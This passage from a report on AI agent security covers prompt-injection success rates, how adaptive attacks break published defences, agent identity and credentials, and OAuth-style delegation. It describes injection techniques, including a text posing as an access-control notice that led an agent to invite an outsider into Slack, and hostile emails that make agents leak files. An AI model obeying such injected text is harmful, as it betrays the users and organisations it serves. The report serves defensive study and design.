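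When an attacker repeatedly targets one agent, correlation between attempts usually means that the formula overstates the chance of at least one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent in ten attempts and over 99 percent in a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. Evidently, some combinations of attack and task work quite often and others hardly ever do, so an attacker gains little by repeating those that rarely work.

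An average attack success rate can be a poor guide to the risk in any particular use. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

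### Attackers who adapt

The failure rate also depends on the attacker. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. Fixed templates, such as putting a request into code or splitting it into pieces, succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal. These usually worked within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little.

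Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the most thorough test of this kind on published defences. They took 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers, and designed attacks for each one. Their automated attacks followed a loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Try them on the defended model and score the results.
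3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use those to update the method that proposes the next candidates.

Most of the defences then failed more than 90 percent of the time. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on that task. Spotlighting, a similar defence, marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. On a standard set of fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues found attack success rates as low as 1 percent against these two defences. Their search attack raised the rate above 95 percent for both. One successful text was disguised as an access-control notice that required a credential check before posting to an external channel. The "prerequisite" steps it listed began with inviting an outsider to the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the user's request could not help much, because the text presented the attacker's task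 as a step towards completing that request.

In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, both defenses against prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results therefore don't measure how likely an ordinary criminal is to succeed. They do show that a low success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence of how well a defence will stop new ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This conjecture is unproven and is based on attackers' record of defeating defences, first for image classifiers and then for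 language models.

### Measured rates in 2026

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, two months before it released the successor, Fable 5.2. The safeguards in the table are extra models that inspect tool results before the agent acts on them. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
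|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts. Gray Swan built both automated attackers and trained the stronger one longer and on more varied attacks. That alone raised the success rate against the protected system about sixfold. For Claude Opus 5, a sister model, the success rate without protections rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent. Using the lower rate in the formula as a property of the model would have greatly underestimated the stronger attacker's chance of success.

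The coding results partly reflect a different model, because when Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity content is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the unprotected coding tests, every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 369 and 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Fable 5.1 may be far more resistant, or the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before Fable 5.1 could fail on them. In either case, customers use the two models and the filter together.

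The zero for browsing is the best result in the table, and Opus 5 had already achieved the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. By a common statistical rule, no successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about three in 110, or 2.7 percent. For its September browser test, Anthropic also reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test did not measure what an attacker could do by adapting to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

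On a separate Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks drawn from public competitions, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1 percent of the time after one attempt and 1.0 percent after 15, without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Among other companies' models, the best failed 9.2 percent of the time after 15 attempts, and most failed between 24 and 53 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77 percent of attempts against the three GPT-5.6 models. Users' direct attempts to override GPT-5.6 Sol's rules succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks, so their percentages can't be used to rank the companies.

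Comparisons over time need the same caution. Anthropic reported that in an earlier browser test, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent succeeded with improved safeguards. VentureBeat gives 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 alone in May 2026 and 0.5 percent with safeguards. The higher rate for Opus 4.8 alone is probably due to stronger attacks rather than a weaker model, since Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors on the May test.

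Anthropic considers its coding and screen tests harsher than real life, because a real attacker does not know the victim's exact setup and may be noticed after repeated attempts. That is fair for attacks tried directly on the victim, but an attacker can also subscribe to the same product, rehearse on his own account and send the victim only the message that worked. The victim would not see the rehearsals, though the provider might. Attacks can also carry over between models, as some built against Opus 4.7 did to Fable 5.1 when its safeguards were off.

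### Buggy programs and fallible employees

Companies depend on ordinary software that has bugs and on employees who are unpredictable and fall for fraud. If a 1 percent failure rate were enough to rule out using a model as a guard, it might seem to rule out ordinary software and employees too.

Securing agents is more like securing conventional software than critics of agents tend to acknowledge. A kernel bug can be worse than a model that enforces security unreliably, because an attacker who knows the bug may get in every time. The military's tiger teams, which always found a way in, were in much the same position as Gray Swan's attackers are today.

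Repairing a model differs from repairing code, though. A developer who understands a bug can usually find the faulty lines, change them and run the old attack again to confirm that it no longer works. Once a permission check is corrected, the code enforces its rule for every input. When a company retrains a model on a successful attack, similar attacks become less likely to work, but the company has no faulty line to correct and no way to establish which variations will still succeed. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined included several that trained models on known attacks, and none of the 12 withstood new ones.

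Employees are the closer comparison, because they too take instructions in ordinary language and have to judge which ones are genuine. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI now describes prompt injection in terms of social engineering, the trickery that fraudsters use on staff. A good agent may well fall for fewer fraudulent emails than a tired clerk does. Companies can also test an agent on thousands of attacks before giving it any work, which employees would not tolerate.

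Agents running the same model are likely to have the same weakness, and a fraudster can practise on an exact copy of them. Employees vary more, so a fraudulent email that fools one accountant may look odd to another, who warns the rest. Employees also have jobs and reputations to lose, and they remember being fooled. An agent may start its next task with no record of the last one, although a fix from the provider reaches every copy at once.

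A component that sometimes fails can be acceptable if the damage it can cause is limited. Companies don't rely on employees' judgement alone. A bank, for example, limits what one clerk can pay out and requires a second signature above that amount. Its statistical models miss some card fraud, which it accepts because it can cap the losses and reverse many of the payments. Email providers accept imperfect spam filters because one unwanted advertisement does little harm. In an operating system, the kernel protects a colleague's folder even if the mail program is full of bugs.

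A second model can catch what the first one misses only if it fails on different attacks. Two independent guards that each miss 1 percent of attacks would together miss one in 10,000. In Gray Swan's stronger coding test, with the models' reasoning mode on, Anthropic's added safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 by about 80 percent, from 90.93 percent to 18.21 percent. Against Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted far more attacks on its own, they cut it by only about 19 percent, from 19.47 percent to 15.76 percent. A plausible explanation is that most attacks good enough to fool Sonnet 5 were also good enough to fool the safeguards. Withholding the agent's permission to send anything out avoids this weakness, because then no wording in an email can make it send the employee's files to a stranger.

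## Giving an agent its own identity and credentials

A mail server often can't tell an agent from the employee it works for, so it can't bar the agent from sending messages without also barring the employee. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, observes that organisations typically treat agents as human users, shared service accounts or stateless workloads (server programs that keep nothing between requests). He argues that each agent should instead be a principal in its own right, with an accountable owner.

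### How agents log in now

The simplest way to connect an agent to an account is to give it the user's password. If an employee does this with her email, the mail server records the agent's messages as hers. This is impersonation, which means acting under another principal's identity so that the service can't tell the two apart. If a message leaks a contract, the log can't show whether she sent it herself, asked the agent to send it, or didn't know that the agent had obeyed a hostile email. Neither she nor her employer can then prove whether she was at fault. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, points out that this matters most in areas such as payments and health records, where a party must not be able to deny later what it did. The employee also has to change her own password to shut the agent out.

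A coding agent on a developer's laptop may not need a password, because it runs under her user account and the kernel treats it as her. NIST says that agents installed this way are hard to list in a central register, and that the practice encourages people to leave credentials in local files.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and several programs often share one. Suppose three agents and an old backup script all use an account called "reporting", and one of them deletes a customer record. The log shows only the account name, so an auditor can't tell which program deleted the record or whose request started the job. Disabling the account would stop all four programs.

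Many agents use an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. It is a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The keys also tend to give access to the whole service instead of one part of it, and people leave them in configuration files, notes and logs. The attack on Claude Code stole keys from such a file. After a theft like this, the service's log would show the same key whether the agent or the thief used it.

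The blog IAMDevBox cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53 percent relied on static API keys and 8.5 percent used OAuth. The analysis did not weight servers by how heavily they are used, so the share of traffic that depends on static keys could be quite different.

### The Agent Identity Management System

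Kasselman and colleagues' draft describes an alternative, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which is a set of functions that a company can divide among several products. The draft treats an agent as a workload, the cloud industry's word for a running piece of software. Large companies already have many workloads that must log in to each other with nobody present to type a password, and AIMS reuses the methods those companies developed.

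Engineers from four companies published the first version in March 2026, and authors from OpenAI and Okta, which sells login systems, had joined by the July version. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) then adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from being a standard.

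Under the July version, the company first gives the employee's mail agent exactly one unique identifier. WIMSE defines the general format, and the most widely used example comes from the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an older open framework for identifying workloads. A SPIFFE identifier contains a trust domain, which is the organisation or system that manages the name, and a path within it, as in `spiffe://example.com/agents/mail-summary`. The agent's identifier must not change while the identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it.

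Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential. The agent's software holds a private key, which it never sends out. An issuer run by the company signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to the mail agent's identifier. The statement can be a certificate, like the ones websites use, or a Workload Identity Token, a WIMSE format that the agent sends with each request. A service that trusts the issuer can check the signature even if it has never dealt with the agent before.

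The issuer needs evidence that the program requesting a credential is the mail agent. It examines the environment in which the program runs, because giving the agent a starting password would bring back the problem that AIMS is meant to remove. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, can look up in the kernel the requesting process's user ID and the program file it came from. An issuer can also use measurements from a security chip, records of where the code originated, or a statement from the system's operator. This evidence can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier it receives and how long the credential lasts.

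The draft leaves the choice of checks to each deployment. One company might require evidence from hardware while another accepts an administrator's word, and both would comply with the draft. A service that accepts credentials from outside its own company therefore needs to know which checks the issuer uses.

Every credential must have an expiry time, and the draft recommends a short life without giving a number. If a credential lasts one hour, someone who steals it along with its private key has at most an hour to use them. The system renews credentials automatically and can repeat its checks on the environment each time. Short lives and automatic renewal reduce the need for a separate way to cancel credentials, though an hour is a long time for an agent that acts every few seconds. For emergencies, the draft suggests that systems alert each other to events such as a disabled account, and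 cut off access when they receive an alert.

### Proving possession at each request

A stolen API key works because the service checks only the key. AIMS lets the service also check that the caller controls a private key, and the caller can prove this without revealing the private key.

An agent can prove its identity with mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. On the ordinary web, only the site presents one. Mutual TLS works well if the agent connects directly to the mail server. But many companies put a gateway in between, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one, so the mail server receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

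The agent can also sign something for each request. In one WIMSE method, it sends its identity token together with a proof token that it has just signed with its private key. The mail server can then check four things:

1. An issuer it trusts signed the identity token, and the token has not expired.
2. The signature on the proof token matches the public key in the identity token.
3. The proof token names this mail server as its intended recipient and has not expired.
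4. The proof token's unique number has not appeared before.

An attacker who finds the identity token in a log can't pass the second check without the private key. Copying the proof token as well doesn't help much, because it soon expires and a server that checks for reuse will reject it.

Another WIMSE method signs parts of the web request, including a fingerprint of its content, so that nobody along the way can alter the message unnoticed. But signing the "request target" usually protects only the path and query, not the server's name, which engineers have to include separately.

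AIMS also allows weaker credentials. One of the SPIFFE formats it lists is a short-lived bearer token, which works for anyone who steals it until it expires. Agents may also exchange their main credential for another kind to reach an older system that can't read the new ones. These exceptions let companies introduce AIMS gradually, much as most SSH servers once supported both versions of the protocol. But a company can say it follows AIMS while some of its services still accept a stolen credential.

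### Keeping credentials away from the model

The draft prohibits giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or its tools' credentials. When the employee asks for her product-launch summary, the model should return only something like "search mail for the launch". The harness then adds the token, signs the request and sends it. The token never enters the context, so a hostile email can't make the model output it.

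Leaving the private key out of the prompt isn't enough. In the Claude Code attack, the keys were in a file the agent could open, so a single tool call could bring them into the context. The private key therefore has to be somewhere the agent's tools can't reach, such as a separate process under another user ID or a security chip. The draft recommends hardware storage where available but does not require it.

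Users can also hand over credentials themselves. MCP's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to obtain the user's password and then impersonate them, and MCP's documentation advises against requesting sensitive information this way.

Under Kasselman and colleagues' rule, the model can't copy a token into a message, but it can select a tool call to which the harness will attach the token. They write that the rule prevents the model from "using" credentials as well as disclosing them, but it prevents use only in a narrow sense. An attacker who controls the model's choices can use the employee's mail access without learning the token. The rule still brings a substantial gain, because the attacker can't take the token and use it later from another machine, so the company can end the attack by stopping the agent.

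### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is considering a practical demonstration of methods like these. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and researchers what the demonstration should cover. The paper comes from the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples from commercial products. The paper lists existing standards the project might use, including OAuth, SPIFFE and a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across many systems at once.

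The paper leaves the design of agent identity open. Booth and colleagues ask which details an identity must contain, whether it should last only for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and cancel its keys.

The comment period ran until 2 April, and Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on the results. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on a project website, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). NIST's August post took its topics from the comments and other discussions with the industry. It covers problems that existed before agents did: shared passwords, long-lived keys,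 excessive access, agents on local user accounts and too many requests for human approval.

Responses to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security were similar. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the supporters of unique, verifiable identities for agents, with permissions that an administrator can withdraw at machine speed. It reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their support for agent identities is weaker evidence than their agreement about the gap in the guidelines.

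In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in the series that began in August. NIST had said the post would describe the identity and authorization principles that a durable agent design needs. Its title uses the same term as the IETF draft.

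Practice is well behind these documents, even in government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to the official Doug Cossa.

### What the identity proves

Even a complete AIMS installation does not stop prompt injection. If a hostile email makes the mail agent forward a contract to an outsider, the harness signs the request with a valid credential, and the mail server accepts the identifier, expiry time and signature.

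These checks prove that the company's mail agent made the request, provided that nobody has stolen its key and that the issuer checked the environment properly, but they don't show whose instructions the agent was following. Renewing the credential wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the hostile text in the email is only data in the model's context and doesn't change the program file, the user ID or the machine.

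Website certificates have the same limit. A certificate shows that the browser has reached the address in its address bar, but a fraudster can get a valid one for an address he owns. Many people took the padlock icon to mean that a site was honest, which is one reason Google removed it from Chrome's address bar in 2023. A "verified agent" label could mislead people in the same way.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of safe behaviour, and that agents should need a safety certificate to work in sensitive settings. Such a certificate could keep out agents that fail easy tests. It would be much less useful for predicting how an agent will behave under attack, because test results depend heavily on the attacker. A certificate based on the weaker of Gray Swan's two coding attackers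 would have badly understated the risk from the stronger one.

A separate identity is useful even though it doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. An administrator can give the mail agent fewer rights than the employee, or switch it off while the employee keeps working. After an incident, investigators can search the logs for everything the agent did, including on services where nobody had noticed a problem. A company can't do any of this reliably if its agents use employees' passwords.

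An agent's identity still has to be traceable to a person, because nobody can discipline or sue a mail agent. This is why Kalyanasundaram wants each agent to have an owner, and NIST wants the agent's credentials linked to the user or system that operates it. AIMS handles this in its authorization layer, where an access token can identify both the user and the agent.

### Should identity include the model, the prompt and the tools?

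Two agents with the same harness can behave very differently if they use different models or tools. A service might reasonably want to know which model and tools an agent uses before it accepts a request, but someone has to confirm each detail, and some of them change while the agent is working.

| Detail | Who can confirm it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | The issuer, by measuring the program | With each new release |
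| Model version | Often only the model's provider | With an update or a switch to another model |
| Standing instructions | The agent's operator | With each edit |
| Available tools | The harness | Whenever the agent discovers or loses a tool |
| Emails and web pages in the context | Nobody in advance | At almost every step |

The model version in an agent's credential can be wrong even when everyone is honest. Most companies reach the model over the Internet, so they can't measure it as they would a program on their own machine and have to accept the provider's word. The provider may also use more than one model, as Anthropic did when its cybersecurity filter diverted requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. A credential that named Fable 5.1 would have been wrong for those requests.

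An operator could add a hash of an agent's standing instructions to its credentials. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, so it would reveal if an employee secretly removed a safety rule. It would not reveal prompt injection through a hostile email, because the email arrives later and leaves the standing instructions unchanged. Hashing the entire context would produce a new value at almost every step, and the service checking the credentials could not tell which values were safe.

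If these details were part of the identifier, every correction to a prompt would create a new principal. Administrators would have to grant the agent's permissions again, and auditors would have to piece together one agent's history from dozens of names. Android avoids this problem for apps. An app keeps its user ID through an update as long as the same developer's key signs the new version, even if the code is completely different.

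AIMS allows a similar separation. The identifier stays the same, while the credential may carry extra attributes, and the issuer can consider the software's configuration each time it renews the credential. It is probably most practical to record the model version, a hash of the standing instructions and the tool list in short-lived credentials or logs rather than in the identifier. A bank could then refuse agents with a certain tool, and investigators could find every action taken under a faulty prompt. The log would need to record the model version for each response, because an agent could switch models before its credential is renewed.

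If agents sent all of this to every service, an attacker who runs a website could read each visiting agent's model version and choose the hostile text that works best against it. To protect privacy, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that tokens disclose as little sensitive information as possible, and the same caution makes sense for security.

### Why consumer agents are harder to identify

A company can control its agents, the issuer of their credentials and many of the services they use. It can register the agents, decide which checks they must pass and configure its own mail server to trust the issuer. Certificates, signed tokens and OAuth, which predate agents, can be adapted for this because they still prove which program is calling when that program is an agent.

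A shop or a bank knows much less about a customer's agent. It didn't install the agent and may never have heard of its issuer. If the customer has given the agent her password, the agent's requests may look just like hers. Checks on the agent's environment don't help much either when it runs on her own laptop, because she controls the machine and can change the software that the issuer wants to measure. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's initial project to agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

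A company that hosts agents could vouch for them. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an author at Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier and never reuses it, so a new agent can't inherit the permissions of one that no longer exists. The platform has a separate issuer for each customer, and the issuer signs a statement that the agent exchanges for an access token. The service decides once whether to trust that issuer, using the keys and other information the issuer publishes, so it doesn't have to register each agent separately.

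This helps with hosted agents if the platform and the service both adopt the method. It does little for someone who downloads an open-source agent and runs it at home. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, has proposed tying agents' names to Internet domains, a method more people could use. But the bank needs to know whether the agent belongs to this customer, and a domain name shows only who registered the address.

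The incentives resemble those that held back DNSSEC more than those that spread SSH. A company can benefit immediately from giving its own agents identities, but a consumer gains little until her agent's maker, a credential issuer and the websites she uses have all made changes. Identifying her agent may even put her at a disadvantage, because a shop that wants to keep agents out can block those that identify themselves, while those that use a customer's password get through.

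The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords), is looking at ways to give agents credentials linked to their users' identities. NIST says this work is in its early phases and expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Typing a password into an agent takes a few seconds and works on many of the sites the user already visits.

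## Passing limited authority from a person to an agent and onward

OAuth replaced the practice of giving a program the user's password. It works well when one program calls one service, but less well when an agent passes part of its task to another agent, which then has to call a service itself.

### How OAuth works

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, illustrate OAuth with an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from her airline. The exchange has six steps:

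1. The calendar sends the traveller's browser to the airline's authorization server. The request names the calendar, the access it wants (the scope, here reading itineraries) and a hash of a random secret that the calendar has just generated.
2. She logs in on the airline's page, so the calendar never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the calendar with a short-lived code.
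4. The calendar sends the code directly to the authorization server, along with the random secret and any credential of its own. A thief who intercepted the code can't use it without the secret.
5. The authorization server returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the calendar can later exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.
6. The calendar presents the access token to the airline's itinerary service, which checks it and returns the itinerary.

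OpenID Connect adds a second token to this exchange, the ID token, which the calendar uses to identify who logged in. A "sign in with Google" button relies on it.

Step 2 requires the traveller to be at her browser and to understand what she is approving. Understanding it is fairly easy when she is approving a calendar, whose code does one fixed job. It is harder with an agent, which could use the same permission to add her flight to a diary or, after reading a hostile email, to tell a burglar when she will be away.

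It is also harder to establish how much authority she meant to give. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that clicking a button is a clear grant that a service can record. A user may instead forward an agent a long email thread with a one-line instruction, and the agent has to work out what she has authorised.

OAuth is also designed for one person granting access to one program. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions. If the agent uses everyone's combined permissions, members can read files through it that they couldn't open themselves. If it uses only the permissions all twelve share, it may not be able to do much. Current frameworks can't express either rule.

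### Naming the agent in the token

An access token can name only the user, or it can name the user and the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard for swapping one token for another, call the first impersonation and the second delegation. Suppose an employee has asked a travel agent, here a program, to book a trip through her company's travel service. The two tokens might look like this:

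| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (whose authority this is) | employee@example.com | employee@example.com |
| `act` (who is using it) | absent | travel-agent |
| `aud` (which service may accept it) | travel-service | travel-service |
| `scope` (what it permits) | trips:book | trips:book |
| `exp` (when it expires) | 10:15 | 10:15 |

The impersonation token and the delegation token have the same scope and expiry time, so impersonation doesn't have to give the agent all of the employee's permissions. But only the delegation token identifies the agent to the travel service. The service can then log both names, or let the employee cancel a trip but not the agent.

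Agents commonly impersonate people, even where mistakes are expensive. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that private equity firms use agents to examine takeover targets under the partners' logins. At some insurers, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

Kasselman and colleagues use a slightly different delegation token, which keeps the user in `sub` but puts the agent in `client_id`, an existing field for the program that requested the token. This needs fewer changes to existing software, but a service has to know which field to check. McGuinness (2026), an independent author, notes in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that no existing standard defines a consistent way to represent the agent across different kinds of token.

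### Two papers on delegation to agents

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a system in which the user logs in to an OpenID provider, the service that issues ID tokens, and registers her agent there. She then gives the agent a delegation token. A bank or shop that deals with the agent can check three things:

- The user's ID token, which is the same kind she uses for ordinary logins.
- An agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
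- The delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and states what the agent may do and until when.

Because the delegation token refers to the other two, a thief can't attach the employee's permission to a different agent. Her signature is also stronger evidence than an ordinary OAuth token, in which the authorization server only reports that she clicked "approve". But few people have a key for signing documents, so a provider would probably have to hold one for them, and services would again have to trust the provider's report that the user approved.

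The proposal would also inform the service of an agent's limits. In the paper's example, a doctor's agent that can read only text logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment, and the agent makes a diagnosis without the video. If the agent had used a token that included this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

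South's paper for the OpenID Foundation followed in October 2025 and focused mainly on where existing designs stop working. It concluded that OAuth was adequate when one organisation controlled both the agent and its tools and the user was present. It found large gaps when an agent worked across organisations, continued for hours after the user had left, or handed tasks to other agents. Agents that operate a screen avoid OAuth altogether, because they click through a website as the user and the website registers only the user's session.

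The paper called for tokens that name both the user and the agent. The format for such tokens had existed since 2020, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that there was still no common way to check a chain of them by April 2026. In that time, the most visible progress was in the link between an agent and its first tool.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began without any authentication. Its specification included OAuth 2.1 from March 2025, and by June it also required the agent's software to name the intended server when requesting a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Without that rule, a malicious server could obtain a token that worked on other servers.

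The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets an agent's software start without knowing how a server is protected. The software sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it but returns the location of its authorization server and, usually, the scopes the request needs. The software then opens the user's browser for the OAuth steps above. The server must reject any token that was not meant for it.

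A server must also not pass on the tokens it receives, because a token that works at several services is only as safe as the least secure of them. If the server needs to call an airline's service, it has to obtain a separate token from the airline's authorization server.

The July revision also addressed a risk that comes from one agent connecting to many servers. An attacker who runs one authorization server can try to trick the agent's software into sending that server an authorization code issued by an honest one. The software now has to record which authorization server it expects a reply from and compare that with the name in the reply. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), servers don't yet have to include their name, though a later version is expected to require it.

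Under these rules, an agent's authority can grow during a task. If a server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, the agent's software should ask for a new token that covers the missing scope and everything it had requested before. This preserves the permissions the user has already granted, but an agent that starts by reading files and later needs to write one ends up with a token that allows both.

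MCP authorization is optional, which may help explain why so few of the servers in the analysis cited by IAMDevBox used OAuth. Under the specification, tools that run on the user's own machine should take credentials from their environment instead of using OAuth, so the stray keys on developers' laptops remain. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an extension for companies, released in June, that lets a company's login system grant access to approved servers. An administrator then makes the access decision that OAuth left to the user at the browser.

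These measures protect only the connection from the agent to the server. The specification doesn't cover how the authorization server works, so it leaves open whether a token must identify the agent separately from the user, and what happens to the user's identity when the server that receives the token calls another service.

### Booking a trip in three hops

Suppose the employee wants a flight to Lisbon for at most €900. Her travel agent finds one and asks a booking agent to reserve it, and the booking agent charges the fare through a payment service. To begin with the easy case, assume that her employer runs an authorization server that all of them trust. The tokens should then look something like this:

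| | Token 1, held by the travel agent | Token 2, sent to the booking agent | Token 3, sent to the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Current actor | Travel agent | Travel agent | Booking agent |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Travel agent |
| Accepted by | Employer's travel service | Booking agent | Payment service |
| Scope | Search, book, pay | Book, pay | Pay |
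| Further limits | Lisbon, 3–6 March, up to €900 | One return flight, up to €420 | One payment of €412 to the airline |
| Lifetime | One hour | Ten minutes | One minute |

The first hop uses standard OAuth. The employee logs in and approves the request, and the travel agent receives token 1. Ordinary scopes are short labels such as `trips:book`, so the destination and budget need extra fields that every service involved interprets the same way.

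The travel agent shouldn't send token 1 to the booking agent, because the booking agent could use it to make other bookings. Instead, the travel agent uses token exchange. It sends the authorization server token 1, which shows on whose behalf it is acting, and a separate token that proves its own identity. It also states which service it wants to call and what it needs to do there. The authorization server checks the request against its policy and issues token 2. If the travel agent left out the token for its own identity, token 2 could only be an impersonation token.

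The agent should also request access to one service at a time. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a request that lists several scopes and several services is a request for every scope at every service. If the agent requested a single token to search at the airline and pay at the bank, it would also be requesting permission to pay at the airline.

For the third hop, the booking agent exchanges token 2 in the same way. Token 3 has to record two agents, and it does so by placing one inside the other:

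```
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:charge"
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that gave it the task. A longer chain would have more layers.

Inside the payment service, the charge might go through separate programs for fraud checks, currency conversion and bookkeeping. If these programs passed token 3 to each other, an attacker who found it in a log could start a new payment with a different amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service first exchange token 3 for a Transaction Token, which carries the details of one transaction, including the amount, and is valid only for that transaction. It does not work as an access token, so the attacker can't use it to send the payment service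 a new request from outside. The OpenID Foundation reported in March 2026 that few systems had implemented Transaction Tokens.

Payment companies can also ask for evidence from the employee herself. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an "Intent Mandate" that records her instruction and later a "Cart Mandate" for the specific purchase. The payment service receives her signature, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agents in between report. However, if she has authorised a task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets her conditions exactly.

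### Where the link to the employee breaks

The booking agent can easily leave out the employee's name by calling the payment service with its own credential instead of exchanging token 2. OAuth allows this for programs that act for themselves, and it is less work. The request then identifies only the booking agent. The OpenID Foundation describes a chain of four hops in which the last service receives only the identity of its caller, "Agent D", and cannot determine which person started the task.

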